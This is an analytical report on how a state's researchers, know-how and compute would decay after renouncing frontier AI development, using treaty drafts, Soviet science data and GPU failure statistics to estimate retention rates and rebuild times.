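# How fast a state's unused frontier AI capability decays

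## What a state keeps after giving up frontier AI, and how to measure its loss

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the work of building them. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, do nearly all of this work. Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed that states agree to limit or stop it, in some versions for decades, largely because they fear that the models will become capable enough to escape human control. A renunciation is a state's commitment to stop this work, alone or with others.

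A state that renounces frontier AI still has its engineers and data centres, so its position differs from that of a state that never had the technology. Its government may come to regret the decision and will want to know how quickly it could resume. The other parties to an agreement also want to know this, because it determines how much warning they would get. Both need an estimate of how fast an unused capability decays.

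### How a frontier model is made

An AI model is mainly a file of numbers, called weights, and a frontier model has hundreds of billions of them or more. A training program adjusts the weights step by step until the model does well on the tasks its developers set. Anyone with the finished file and enough chips can run the model.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other material. This is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In post-training, developers train the same model further on narrower material, or reward it for good answers, until it can follow instructions and complete long tasks. Developers also do a lot of smaller work around both stages, including trial runs to decide what goes into the main run, tests, and repairs when a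 run goes wrong.

All of this takes people, compute, data and know-how. Compute means chips, plus the data centres and electricity they need. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can do 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. A single H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 96 years to do that many, so developers run thousands of chips at once. Laboratories also use chips for work other than training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates three uses, each of which leaves fewer chips for the others: serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer.

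Know-how includes the methods behind frontier models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list these in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*: the model's architecture, the algorithms that adjust its weights, the selection and generation of data, and the ways of splitting one training run across many chips. Some of this know-how is explicit, meaning that people have written it down in papers, code, logs and manuals. The rest is tacit, meaning that people and teams have learned it through practice and never written it down.

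### Latent capability

A state that has stopped frontier AI development but could resume it has a latent capability. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. Some states without nuclear weapons have the industry, specialists and materials to build them fairly quickly if their situation became bad enough. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, call Japan the clearest example: it has a large civilian nuclear industry, a significant stock of separated plutonium and the industrial capacity to build weapons quickly, but it formally remains a non-nuclear-weapon state.

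Ward-Jackson and McBride carry the idea over to AI under the name "AI latency". Europe, they argue, cannot afford to compete at the frontier (they cite an estimate of $300 billion and a decade for a fully European set of digital technologies), but it would be exposed if it relied on foreign models and somebody cut off its access. So it should hold the capacity to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. They list five things that this would take:

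- a permanent laboratory that adapts open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download
- shared data sets and computing capacity on European soil
- specialists in every step of model building
- governments with practice in switching from one supplier to another
- an agreed trigger for activating the whole arrangement

Ward-Jackson and McBride plan how to build AI latency, but do not study how fast it would fade if a state neglected it. The question hardly comes up under their plan because engineers would be continually adapting models and earning money from it. Japan's civilian nuclear industry likewise keeps reactors running and engineers employed. In both cases, ordinary business provides upkeep (spending or permitted work that slows the capability's loss) as a by-product.

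A state that renounces frontier AI reaches latency by stepping back from the frontier rather than building up to it. It starts at or near the top and gives up, by law, part of the practice that would keep its people skilled. The nuclear comparison also fails in a way that is important for measurement. A state that can build a bomb of 1945 design has a nuclear weapon, but one that can rebuild the best model of the year it stopped has a frontier model only if everyone else stopped too.

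### What the terms of an agreement leave in place

How much a state has left to lose depends first on what it promised. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, is strict compared with similar proposals, but it still lets a state keep a great deal. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The agreement has no end date, and its drafters think the halt might have to last decades.

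Article IV prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training above 10²³ operations for models that existed before the agreement. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Under Article V, each state must bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. A large data centre can stay where it is and in private hands, and its chips can keep running old models while inspectors watch. If inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. Factories may keep making AI chips if the coalition can track them. Article VI lets the coalition's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, cap annual output at a level that is enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly but prevents stockpiling.

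The state keeps its chips in working order. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, on optimistic assumptions about precision and utilisation, would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. On the same assumptions, a declared facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach it in about 28 hours. Such a state has enough hardware to exceed the limit quickly, but inspectors and the fear of consequences hold it back. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that existing chips would allow a quick breakout, and they estimate that a country might need a decade or more if the world had decommissioned its chips and chip factories instead. They chose to let states keep their chips so that existing models could still be used.

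The state also keeps its staff, but the agreement restricts what they may work on. Article VIII covers research on better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and advances in the design and fabrication of AI chips. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models or robots for particular tasks is still allowed. Under Article IX, the United States and China could interview former frontier researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to be AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with a core that probably numbers in the hundreds, so they think it feasible to track many of them. Although they do not discuss it, this monitoring would also give each government an up-to-date record of whom to call back. Article VIII also bars states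 from assisting prohibited research by teaching, supervising or publishing it, so a state could keep its existing specialists but could not lawfully train their successors in the same work.

Data and saved models are affected least. No article requires a state to delete either. Deleting many models would achieve little, because their developers have released the weights and copies exist all over the world.

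A state that withdraws can lose much of this. Article XV requires it to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. The compute available for a restart therefore depends on how the renunciation ends, and an estimate of it is of little use unless it specifies which ending it assumes. If the parties lift the restrictions together, the state has all its chips. If it withdraws by the rules, it has only the small sets below the 16-chip line. If it breaks the agreement, it has the chips for as long as the other parties tolerate it, and Article XII permits them to respond with measures up to destroying the hardware.

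A state keeps more of its capability under a looser agreement than under a strict halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an upper limit on the compute in a training run that the NATO states and China would agree to and later raise in steps. Finke points out that even a limit below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms continue to improve the models. If a treaty contains only that limit, researchers keep working and publishing, and teams stay together and take on new people, but they lose the experience of very large runs. The state could lose almost no people or know-how, or even gain some. Applying a decay rate worked out for a strict halt to this kind of cap would be a mistake.

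### No state has done it

As of early December 2026, no state has given up frontier AI, so nobody has observed the capability decay. Every estimated rate is inferred from staff turnover at companies that kept developing frontier AI, failure rates of chips in use, or nuclear programmes that stopped.

The leading states were not negotiating to give up frontier AI in the autumn of 2026 either. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the United States and nine partners had just signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. American officials wanted to work out with China how the two countries could warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

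The nearest thing to a halt was a delay at one company. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the American AI developer Anthropic had put off a training run. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the essay, in which chief executive Dario Amodei says the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the alignment of the next model. Six weeks is too short to measure any decay, and Anthropic was preparing to resume the whole time. A state that has given up the work for ten years has no such restart date to keep its teams together for.

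### Gradual loss and step loss

The simplest measure of decay is the retention rate, the share of an input that is still usable after a stated period, usually a year. If a state retains a share r each year, and the rate stays the same, then after t years it has

R(t) = rᵗ

of what it started with. The half-life, the time in which half of the input is lost, follows by setting R(t) to one half:

half-life = ln 2 ÷ (−ln r)

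where ln is the natural logarithm. A loss of 20% a year means r = 0.8, and the half-life is 0.693 ÷ 0.223, or about 3.1 years.

A capability that shrinks by 5% a month loses about 46% in a year, not 60%, because each month's 5% comes off a smaller remainder. After twelve months, 0.95¹², or about 54%, is left. The table converts a few rates that span the range an analyst is likely to meet.

| Rate of loss | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half-life |
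|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 95% | 77% | 60% | 13.5 years |
| 10% a year | 90% | 59% | 35% | 6.6 years |
| 20% a year | 80% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |
| 40% a year | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 1.4 years |
| 5% a month | 54% | 5% | 0.2% | 1.1 years |

Small differences in the yearly rate of decay compound into large differences in what a state has left after a decade, so a confident ten-year estimate requires a fairly precise yearly rate.

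The formula also holds only if the rate is constant, and often it will not be. Suppose 40% of a research staff leaves in the first year, because those with the best offers abroad go at once, and only 5% of the remainder leaves in each later year. After five years, 49% are still there, but an analyst extrapolating from the first year alone would have predicted 8%. For equipment, extrapolating from early losses can instead overestimate what will remain, because there may be few failures at first and many later. A half-life is therefore a convenient summary of the period the evidence covers, but it is risky to apply it beyond that period.

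Some losses do not follow a curve at all. A step loss comes all at once, as when a foreign supplier cancels a software licence or a cloud company ends a contract. If a share s goes in one step and the rest decays as before, the formula becomes

R(t) = (1 − s) × rᵗ

A state that rented 30% of its compute abroad, lost it on the day of the renunciation and then lost 10% of the remainder each year would have 0.7 × 0.59, or 41%, of its original compute after five years. A sudden loss at the end is more dangerous than one at the start because it is harder to foresee. Under the exit clause proposed by Scher and colleagues, a state might hold nearly all its chips for ten years, as every inspection would confirm, and then lose almost all of them in the year it wanted to use them. Nothing observed in those ten years would reveal the coming loss, so an assessor has to read the contract or treaty to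 find it.

### Idle inputs and inputs with another job

Inputs that a state stops using for frontier development seldom sit idle. Anthropic's delay is a small example. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable moved to safety, monitoring and security, that more than 100 others were due to follow, and that smaller-scale research continued. If a state gave up frontier AI, the same would happen on a larger scale and for longer. Chips that had trained models would serve customers, and researchers would move into medicine, finance or robotics.

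Moving people and chips to other work can either preserve the capability or erode it. An engineer who trains small medical models keeps practicing many of the same skills, while one who has gone into management loses them. Chips in steady use wear, but somebody pays to cool, repair and replace them, which may not happen for chips in a warehouse. The state also has to get its chips and engineers back, when customers have contracts for the chips and the engineers have new careers and mortgages in other cities. If 80% of the researchers still live in the country and could return, far fewer might do so within three months of a request, depending on pay, the law and what they think of the project.

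For each input an analyst should therefore record what it is doing now as well as how much of it exists.

### Frozen and moving frontier

Decay is measured against the level of capability a state would have to reach if it restarted. If all the leading states stop, that level stays where they left off (a frozen frontier). It rises if other states continue (a moving frontier), even as the inputs of the state that stopped erode.

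Some inputs can even grow while the frontier is frozen. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that if a laboratory's stock of chips keeps expanding during a pause, it resumes with more compute than it had when it stopped, and then passes later milestones faster than it would have at full speed without the pause. Between two countries, this growth makes a pause easier to break over time. In Gan's illustrative model, where compute doubles every six months, a follower that needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of a pause needs only 5.74 months two years later. Whether inputs grow depends on the terms of the pause, and the production cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent this growth.

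A state can fall behind without losing anything, because the frontier keeps moving. Leads in this field are short. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Suppose a state with a seven-month lead stops for three years while its rival keeps up its pace. It is now 29 months behind, even if it still has all its engineers and all its chips work. Closing the gap need not take 29 months, since a latecomer can copy published work and buy better chips than it had before. A retention rate of 100% doesn't show the size of the gap or how long it would take to close.

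Measuring lost inputs separately from the frontier's advance helps avoid double counting. If an engineer has forgotten how to run a large training job, the state has lost an input. If the engineer remembers but the rest of the world now does the job differently, the state still has that input, but the frontier has moved. An analyst who marks down the engineer's skill for being out of date, and then adds extra time because the frontier has advanced, counts the same change twice.

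### Why the final measure is time

A state's loss should ultimately be measured by its rebuild time, which is the time from a decision to resume until the state has a model at a stated level. Retention percentages help to estimate this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists, as research still to be done, the similar question of how long an actor would need to produce AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given model capability from different starting points. Governments also think in terms of time, so a minister who hears that a rival has retained 60% of its capability needs that figure converted into months of warning.

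Percentages also cannot be averaged across inputs. If a state has kept 30% of its chips and 70% of its researchers, the 50% average is not a useful measure of what remains, because a training run needs both and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of the other. The useful measure is how long each shortage takes to repair. Finke cites figures from the research organisation Epoch AI showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around 4 months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one takes 12. If the state can buy chips freely, it might fill its hardware gap within about a year. If it needs three years (an invented figure, for illustration) to train or attract the missing researchers, then researchers are the binding input, the one whose shortage sets the rebuild time, even though the state kept a larger share of them than of its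 chips. If its chip supply is cut off, chips become the binding input instead.

When the state can repair all its shortages at the same time, the calculation is

rebuild time = the longest repair time among the inputs + the time to train and test the model

When one repair has to wait for another, as when new staff cannot train until the chips arrive, their times add up instead of overlapping. Legal delays add to the total. A state that follows the withdrawal rules in the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues must wait 12 months before it can begin repairs. Finke recommends a notice period of 4 months.

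The size of the shortage depends on the level of capability the state wants to reach. The "good enough" European model in Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan needs far less than a model at the world's frontier. Even for a fixed level, the requirement can shrink, because the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling each year. A state with a third of its old chips may therefore still have enough. Estimates of rebuild time need to state the target level, because two analysts who agree on every retention rate can still differ by years if one means the old frontier and the other means the current one.

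### Where people end and know-how begins

The easiest mistake in measuring the loss is to count a researcher's departure twice, once as lost staff and once as lost know-how. Suppose that half the researchers leave. An analyst might enter 50% for people and another 50% for know-how, because the knowledge left with them, then multiply the two and report that 25% remains, even though both figures describe the same loss.

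The solution is to fix the boundary between "people" and "know-how". "People" covers the number of staff and each person's skill, including skill that fades for want of practice. "Know-how" covers what is written down and what a team can do together. A loss belongs under people if hiring an equally skilled outsider would repair it. It belongs under know-how if the newcomer would still be stuck, because the logs of earlier runs are gone or because nobody remembers which team used to catch which kind of fault.

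A state's people and know-how can decline separately. If a laboratory closes and all its staff find work at twenty different companies in the same country, the state has kept all its people. The code and explicit know-how may survive on a server, but the group that could take a training run from plan to finished model no longer exists, and putting the same individuals back in one building would not restore it immediately. By contrast, a laboratory that loses a third of its staff evenly across all its teams may lose very little know-how if the rest keep working together on permitted projects.

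Saved model weights need an entry separate from people and know-how, as a possible substitute for staff. They contain much of what a laboratory learned, though its engineers cannot read them like a manual, and a capable enough model can do some of the engineers' work. A separate entry keeps an analyst from counting the same weights twice by raising the estimates for both people and know-how.

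## Estimating the loss of researchers and engineers

A state loses frontier engineers when they emigrate or take other work at home. Those who stay also lose some of their skill if they don't practice it. Each of these losses needs a separate estimate, because they happen at different speeds and some are much easier to reverse than others.

The right salary could bring back an engineer who has moved into banking in the same city within months. An engineer who has emigrated may have a job, a home and eventually citizenship abroad, and the government has little power to bring them back. Faded skills return with practice, usually in less time than they took to learn. But practising on large training runs requires thousands of chips, so engineers may have to wait until the state has its hardware back to regain those skills.

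### How many people, and how much of their effort

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) examines how inspectors could tell whether prohibited research had stopped. Its estimates of the relevant population range from thousands (the technical staff of frontier companies) to tens of millions (all software engineers, plus the employees of AI chip companies). Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. Inspectors have reason to prefer a high count, because anyone who could help a secret project is worth watching. An analyst of decay should start with the smaller group of people who have built frontier models, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 5,000 technical staff.

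Scher also informally guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to about 1–10% of its earlier level. The reasoning is that most people and companies obey the law, partly for fear of punishment, and that investors would withdraw their money. Scher calls the figure speculative and sensitive to how credible the enforcement is.

The 90–99% drop is a forecast of how much less work people would do, and the state could keep much more of its human capability than that figure suggests. Engineers who stop work when the law takes effect still have their skills, so if the government repealed the law a week later, effort could recover almost at once. The state loses those skills only as people go months without practice or move to other careers. An estimate that more than nine-tenths of the people would be lost in the first year, without mass emigration to explain it, probably counts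 withheld effort as lost skill.

### Emigration

The most useful figure for emigration comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which went back to a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

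A loss of 13% in six years works out at 2.3% a year. With only 100 people in the group, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 1.3% and 3.9%.

The rate of 2.3% a year already reflects considerable political pressure. From 2018 the American government restricted or threatened to restrict visas for Chinese students, and prosecutors brought a series of cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. Chinese laboratories were also catching up, which gave people a reason to go home. However, the United States still offered some of the best AI jobs in the world, and a renunciation would abolish many of them. If other states continue frontier development, 2.3% a year therefore looks more like a lower bound than a central estimate for researchers of foreign origin. If all the leading states stop, these researchers would have no foreign frontier laboratory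 to move to, and the rate could stay close to 2.3%.

Researchers who grew up in the country presumably leave less often, so the estimate should be lower for a state whose laboratories employ mostly its own graduates. In the 2019 sample, 31% of those working at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India. The 69% who had taken it outside the United States may have had another country to go back to.

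China looks like such a state. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University (2026) traced the 356 people credited on seven papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

That last figure seems to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang, who found that only a tenth went to China, but the two studies sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and asked where they went. The Hoover Institution started with people who had contributed to a Chinese company's papers, and a researcher who settled permanently in California is unlikely to be among them. The 70% figure therefore should not be used as the chance that an emigrant comes home. Checking where the people in a sample were when the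 researchers picked them reveals this mistake.

The DeepSeek data suggest that people may return even after a long absence. Thirteen contributors had spent five years or more in the United States. Most of them returned, and the length of their stay did not predict whether they would. But they returned to a growing industry that was doing frontier work. A state that had stopped such work could offer the same only after deciding to resume.

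Migration statistics for the whole field are harder to use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, in a data set that leaves out China. Their net inflow (arrivals minus departures) fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, both as 12-month rolling averages. A net inflow of 26 could mean 30 arrivals and 4 departures, or 1,000 arrivals and 974 departures. The difference hardly matters as long as newcomers replace the people who leave, but after a renunciation newcomers might stop coming, and every departure would then be a loss. An estimate of decay therefore needs the number of departures, which can't be worked out from net flows alone.

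### Other work at home

The collapse of the Soviet Union is the closest thing to a natural experiment in which a large state's scientists lost their livelihood. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) reports that the federal budget supplied about 97% of the money for science at the end of the 1980s, and that during the 1990s federal spending on civilian science fell about fivefold and spending from all sources about threefold. Scientists' pay fell to tenth among eleven branches of the economy.

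On an index where 1990 equals 100, the number of people working in Russian research and development fell to 86 in 1991, 68 in 1993, 57 in 1994 and 45 in 1999. The average loss was about 13% a year up to 1994 and just under 5% a year after that. Projecting the early rate forward would have put the 1999 figure at 28, well below the actual 45.

According to one estimate that Dezhina and Graham cite, ten scientists left for other sectors of the Russian economy for each one who emigrated. Estimates of emigration from 1993 to 1996 range from about 7,000 researchers to as many as 40,000, and Ganguli (2012), in *Immigration & Ideas*, calls the published numbers "almost meaningless" because they vary so much. A later measure, based on the addresses that researchers gave in their publications, puts the peak of net emigration at almost nine per 1,000 researchers (under 1%) in 2000, according to Times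 Higher Education's *Russian brain drain eases but emigrants still most highly cited*. On this evidence, an analyst who has time to research only one rate should choose the rate at which people leave for other work within the country, although emigration gets most of the attention.

The Russian rates do not apply directly to AI. Soviet scientists lost their pay but were free to continue their research without it. AI engineers in a state that renounced frontier AI would lose permission to do that work, but many would keep good salaries because companies could still run existing models and build specialised ones. This should slow the move into unrelated jobs. But some engineers joined the field to work at the frontier, and they may not see a well-paid job in medical imaging as a substitute. A combined loss of 5–13% a year, the range between Russia's later and earlier rates, is a defensible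 starting point, but nobody has tested it on AI staff.

### Who goes first

A headcount can misstate the loss because it treats all departures as equal. Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* uses data on more than 15,000 Russian scientists who were publishing in the top Soviet journals shortly before the collapse. Those who emigrated tended to be younger and more productive than those who stayed, and were more likely to be men, to live in Moscow and to have written papers with foreigners. Leading AI researchers share most of these traits, which made it easier for the emigrants to find work abroad.

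The ten people who left the United States in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample fit the pattern. Two founded start-ups, two took leading positions at large Chinese technology companies, and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, set up Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download. His departure was 1% of the group by headcount, but an estimate of lost capability based on that share would be far too low.

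The estimate should also account for the age of the remaining staff. People under 40 made up about a third of Russia's researchers in 1994 and about a quarter in 1998. Ageing makes little difference over five years, but over twenty it could matter more than emigration, particularly under a treaty that forbids experienced staff to train successors in the prohibited work.

Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares how losing scientists and losing facilities affected the output of university departments. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and Allied bombing later destroyed university facilities. Both losses varied across departments, so Waldinger could estimate their effects separately. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. The dismissal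 of star scientists was especially damaging. Losing 10% of its facilities temporarily lowered a department's output by about 0.05 standard deviations.

This is good evidence that people are harder to replace than buildings, but weaker evidence that they are harder to replace than AI chips, because a mathematician of the 1930s needed little equipment and a modern AI laboratory can do almost nothing without a data centre. Two earlier studies by Waldinger, which Ganguli summarises in *Immigration & Ideas*, suggest that the expulsion of leading scientists lowered the productivity of younger cohorts but did not affect colleagues of the same rank. If that holds for AI, a state could lose several of its best researchers and notice little at first, because the harm would appear years later in the people they would have taught.

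### Paying researchers to stay

Upkeep can slow these losses, and the Soviet collapse also produced an unusually clean test of this. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave about 26,000 scientists $500 each, about a year's salary. To qualify, a scientist needed three papers in listed journals since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) used this rule to compare nearly identical scientists. For example, a physicist with one paper from 1988 and two from 1992 would have qualified, but one with a paper from 1987 and two from 1992 would not.

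Scientists just inside the eligibility cutoff were about 15 percentage points more likely to receive a grant than those just outside it. Ganguli scaled up the difference in outcomes between the two groups to estimate a grant's effect on scientists who received one because of the rule. A grant raised the share still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from a baseline of 50%. It also added 1.9 papers per person between 1994 and 1997, when similar scientists without a grant published 1.7. In the published version of the study, which uses the same eligibility rule, Ganguli (2017) also concludes that the grants kept people in science and had long-lasting effects.

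The $500 grants had these effects because the recipients had so little other money. Ganguli found that the grants helped keep scientists in science only outside Moscow. In Moscow, other jobs paid better and other funders were active. AI engineers, like scientists in Moscow, can choose among many employers, so a retention grant would have to compete with those employers' salaries. If a year's pay is $500,000 (an invented figure), paying 5,000 people for a year would cost $2.5 billion, and the effect would probably still be smaller than it was outside Moscow.

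The effect on emigration was also mixed. In Moscow the grant cut emigration among those who stayed in science by 32 percentage points, but across the whole sample the effect was not statistically significant. A second grant of $1,000, for the teams of the most cited scientists, raised the team leader's output and seems to have made later emigration easier, probably because foreign universities want productive scientists. A government that pays engineers to keep their skills current also risks making it easier for them to emigrate, unless it gives them a reason to stay.

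### Skill in those who stay

The skill estimate should cover only what engineers forget, because new methods developed elsewhere are counted as part of the frontier's advance. Estimates of forgetting vary widely. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and colleagues, 1998) pooled experiments that retested people on a task they had learned and then stopped practising. There was almost no loss right after training, but after more than a year without practice, average performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations. The average person would then score at about the 8th percentile of the group's original results. That percentile is a rank within the group, so it would be a mistake to use 92% in a decay formula as the share of skill lost.

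Those results are close to a worst case. The participants had often learned the task recently and then stopped practicing completely, while a frontier engineer has years of experience and would keep using much of it. However, the participants lost skill at mental tasks that demand accuracy faster than at physical tasks. This also applies to engineers, whose work includes such mental tasks as finding out why a run across 10,000 chips has started to go wrong.

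*Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2022) studied experienced Greek teachers who had to wait for a post, some much longer than others, and compared the test scores of their later pupils. The results imply that teachers lost 4.3% of their skill for each year out of the job, which leaves about 80% after five years. This rate is a reasonable guide to engineers who have left AI altogether. Those who continue in permitted AI work should lose less.

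*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) uses online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how fast the skills employers asked for changed in each occupation. Graduates in computer science and engineering start with a large pay advantage that shrinks quickly, because new skills replace the ones they learned. This matters a great deal to a state that stops alone, but it should be counted as part of the frontier's advance, not in the skill estimate.

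Engineers on permitted projects can keep practising small experiments, but under a strict halt they would get no practice with large runs. Scher cites research that found about half of the new algorithmic methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments small enough to be permitted, using less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. But practitioners quoted by Scher report that many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large ones. Judging which ideas will survive takes experience with large runs, so this judgment is probably the part of an engineer's skill that fades first.

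### A worked example

Suppose a state has 1,000 frontier engineers on the day it renounces. Each year, 3% of those still in permitted AI work emigrate (within the range from Sheehan and Zhuang's data) and 10% move to unrelated work at home. The total, 13%, is the early Russian rate. Suppose also, for simplicity, that nobody who leaves returns before the government calls them back, and that nobody who has changed work emigrates later.

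We assume that people in permitted AI work lose 2% of their skill a year. Everyone else loses 4.3% a year, as the Greek teachers did. The calculation treats this second group as having all left on the first day, which slightly overstates their loss.

The last assumption is the share who would return within six months of a call: 90% of those in permitted AI work, 40% of those in other work at home and 10% of those abroad. No study supports these three numbers. For each group,

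usable engineers = people in the group × share who return × remaining skill

and the total is the sum over the three groups.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In permitted AI work | 870 | 659 | 498 |
| In other work at home | 100 | 263 | 386 |
| Abroad | 30 | 79 | 116 |
| Would return within six months | 826 | 706 | 614 |
| Usable engineers, after loss of skill | 808 | 657 | 539 |

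(The figures are rounded, so a column may not add up exactly.)

After five years, 884 of the original 1,000 still live in the country, but the state can count on the equivalent of only 539. Even on the first day, one engineer in ten would not have answered a call, so a tenth of the capacity was already missing. Fitting a single half-life to these numbers would obscure this initial step loss.

Changing one assumption at a time shows where better evidence would help most. Doubling the emigration rate lowers the year-five result from 539 to about 475, and doubling both rates of skill loss lowers it to about 470. If only 10% of those in other work would return, instead of 40%, the result is about 445. Doubling the rate at which people change work has the largest effect, lowering the result to about 430. The assumptions with the least evidence behind them are therefore among those that affect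 the result most. A government could improve them cheaply by asking former staff every year what they do now and on what terms they would return.

The total also counts five engineers who retain 80% of their skill as equal to four who retain all of it. This is acceptable for routine work but misleading for the core group of a few hundred people, so an analyst should track them individually.

### Errors in other people's estimates

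The most common error is to count everyone with an AI qualification as frontier staff. The 220,520 American authors and inventors in the AI Index outnumber the 5,000 technical staff of the top companies by 44 to one, and many of them work in fields such as healthcare or image processing. An estimate based on such a number will show a huge reserve whatever happens at the frontier. One way to test an estimate is to recalculate it as if the three largest laboratories had lost all their staff; if the result barely changes, the estimate covers the wrong people.

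Using companies' staff turnover causes the opposite mistake, overstating the national loss, because it includes people who move between American companies, such as from OpenAI to Anthropic. The venture capital firm SignalFire, in its *State of Talent Report* (2025), put two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic and 67% for OpenAI, which corresponds to annual losses of about 11% and 18%. Turnover can also be far lower among the most important people than among staff in general. At DeepSeek, the Hoover Institution found 31 people who had worked on all seven papers, about as many as had worked on all of the first five a year earlier. Since anyone on all seven must also have been on the first five, the company seems to have kept nearly all of this core group. An estimate of national loss above 10% a year may be based on a company's staff records, so its source is worth checking.

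Payrolls can also overstate how many researchers remain, as they did in Russia. Many scientists stayed on their institute's books while earning their living elsewhere, and Dezhina and Graham report anecdotal estimates that only about a tenth of researchers were working full time in science and technology. The official staff of the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the country's basic research, fell by only 6.5% from 1991 to 1993, although laboratories were short of supplies and some scientists had gone months without pay. When reported staff numbers hold steady while budgets collapse, an analyst should ask how many of those people ran an experiment in the past month.

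## Estimating the loss of chips and of access to compute

The loss of compute is easier to estimate than the loss of staff, because an analyst can count chips and their operators log the faults. A burnt-out chip is a permanent loss, though, whereas a government can ask an engineer who has left to come back.

A state loses compute when its chips break and nobody can repair or replace them. Its chips can also keep working but fall behind as clusters in other countries grow. If it rents compute or imports chips, a decision in another country can cut off its access. Breakage is slow and fairly predictable, but a foreign supplier can end a contract in a day.

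### How often chips fail

Most AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), such as Nvidia's H100. The best-known figures on GPU failures come from the American company Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. During 54 days of training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. If each of these 220 interruptions meant a dead chip, the yearly loss would be

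220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1%

(Meta's table also gives the 148 as 30.1% of all interruptions, which would fit 126 and a yearly loss of about 8%. But the counts in the table add up to 419 only with 148.)

This figure overstates permanent loss. The chips in a large training run work in step, so a fault in one can stop them all, even if a reset fixes it a few minutes later. One bad machine can also stop a run many times. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta run in which seven servers caused 37 interruptions by corrupting numbers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a clearer case at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, whose system detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, or about four per chip. The system still spent 97% of the time on useful training, so very few of those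 failures can have been dead chips.

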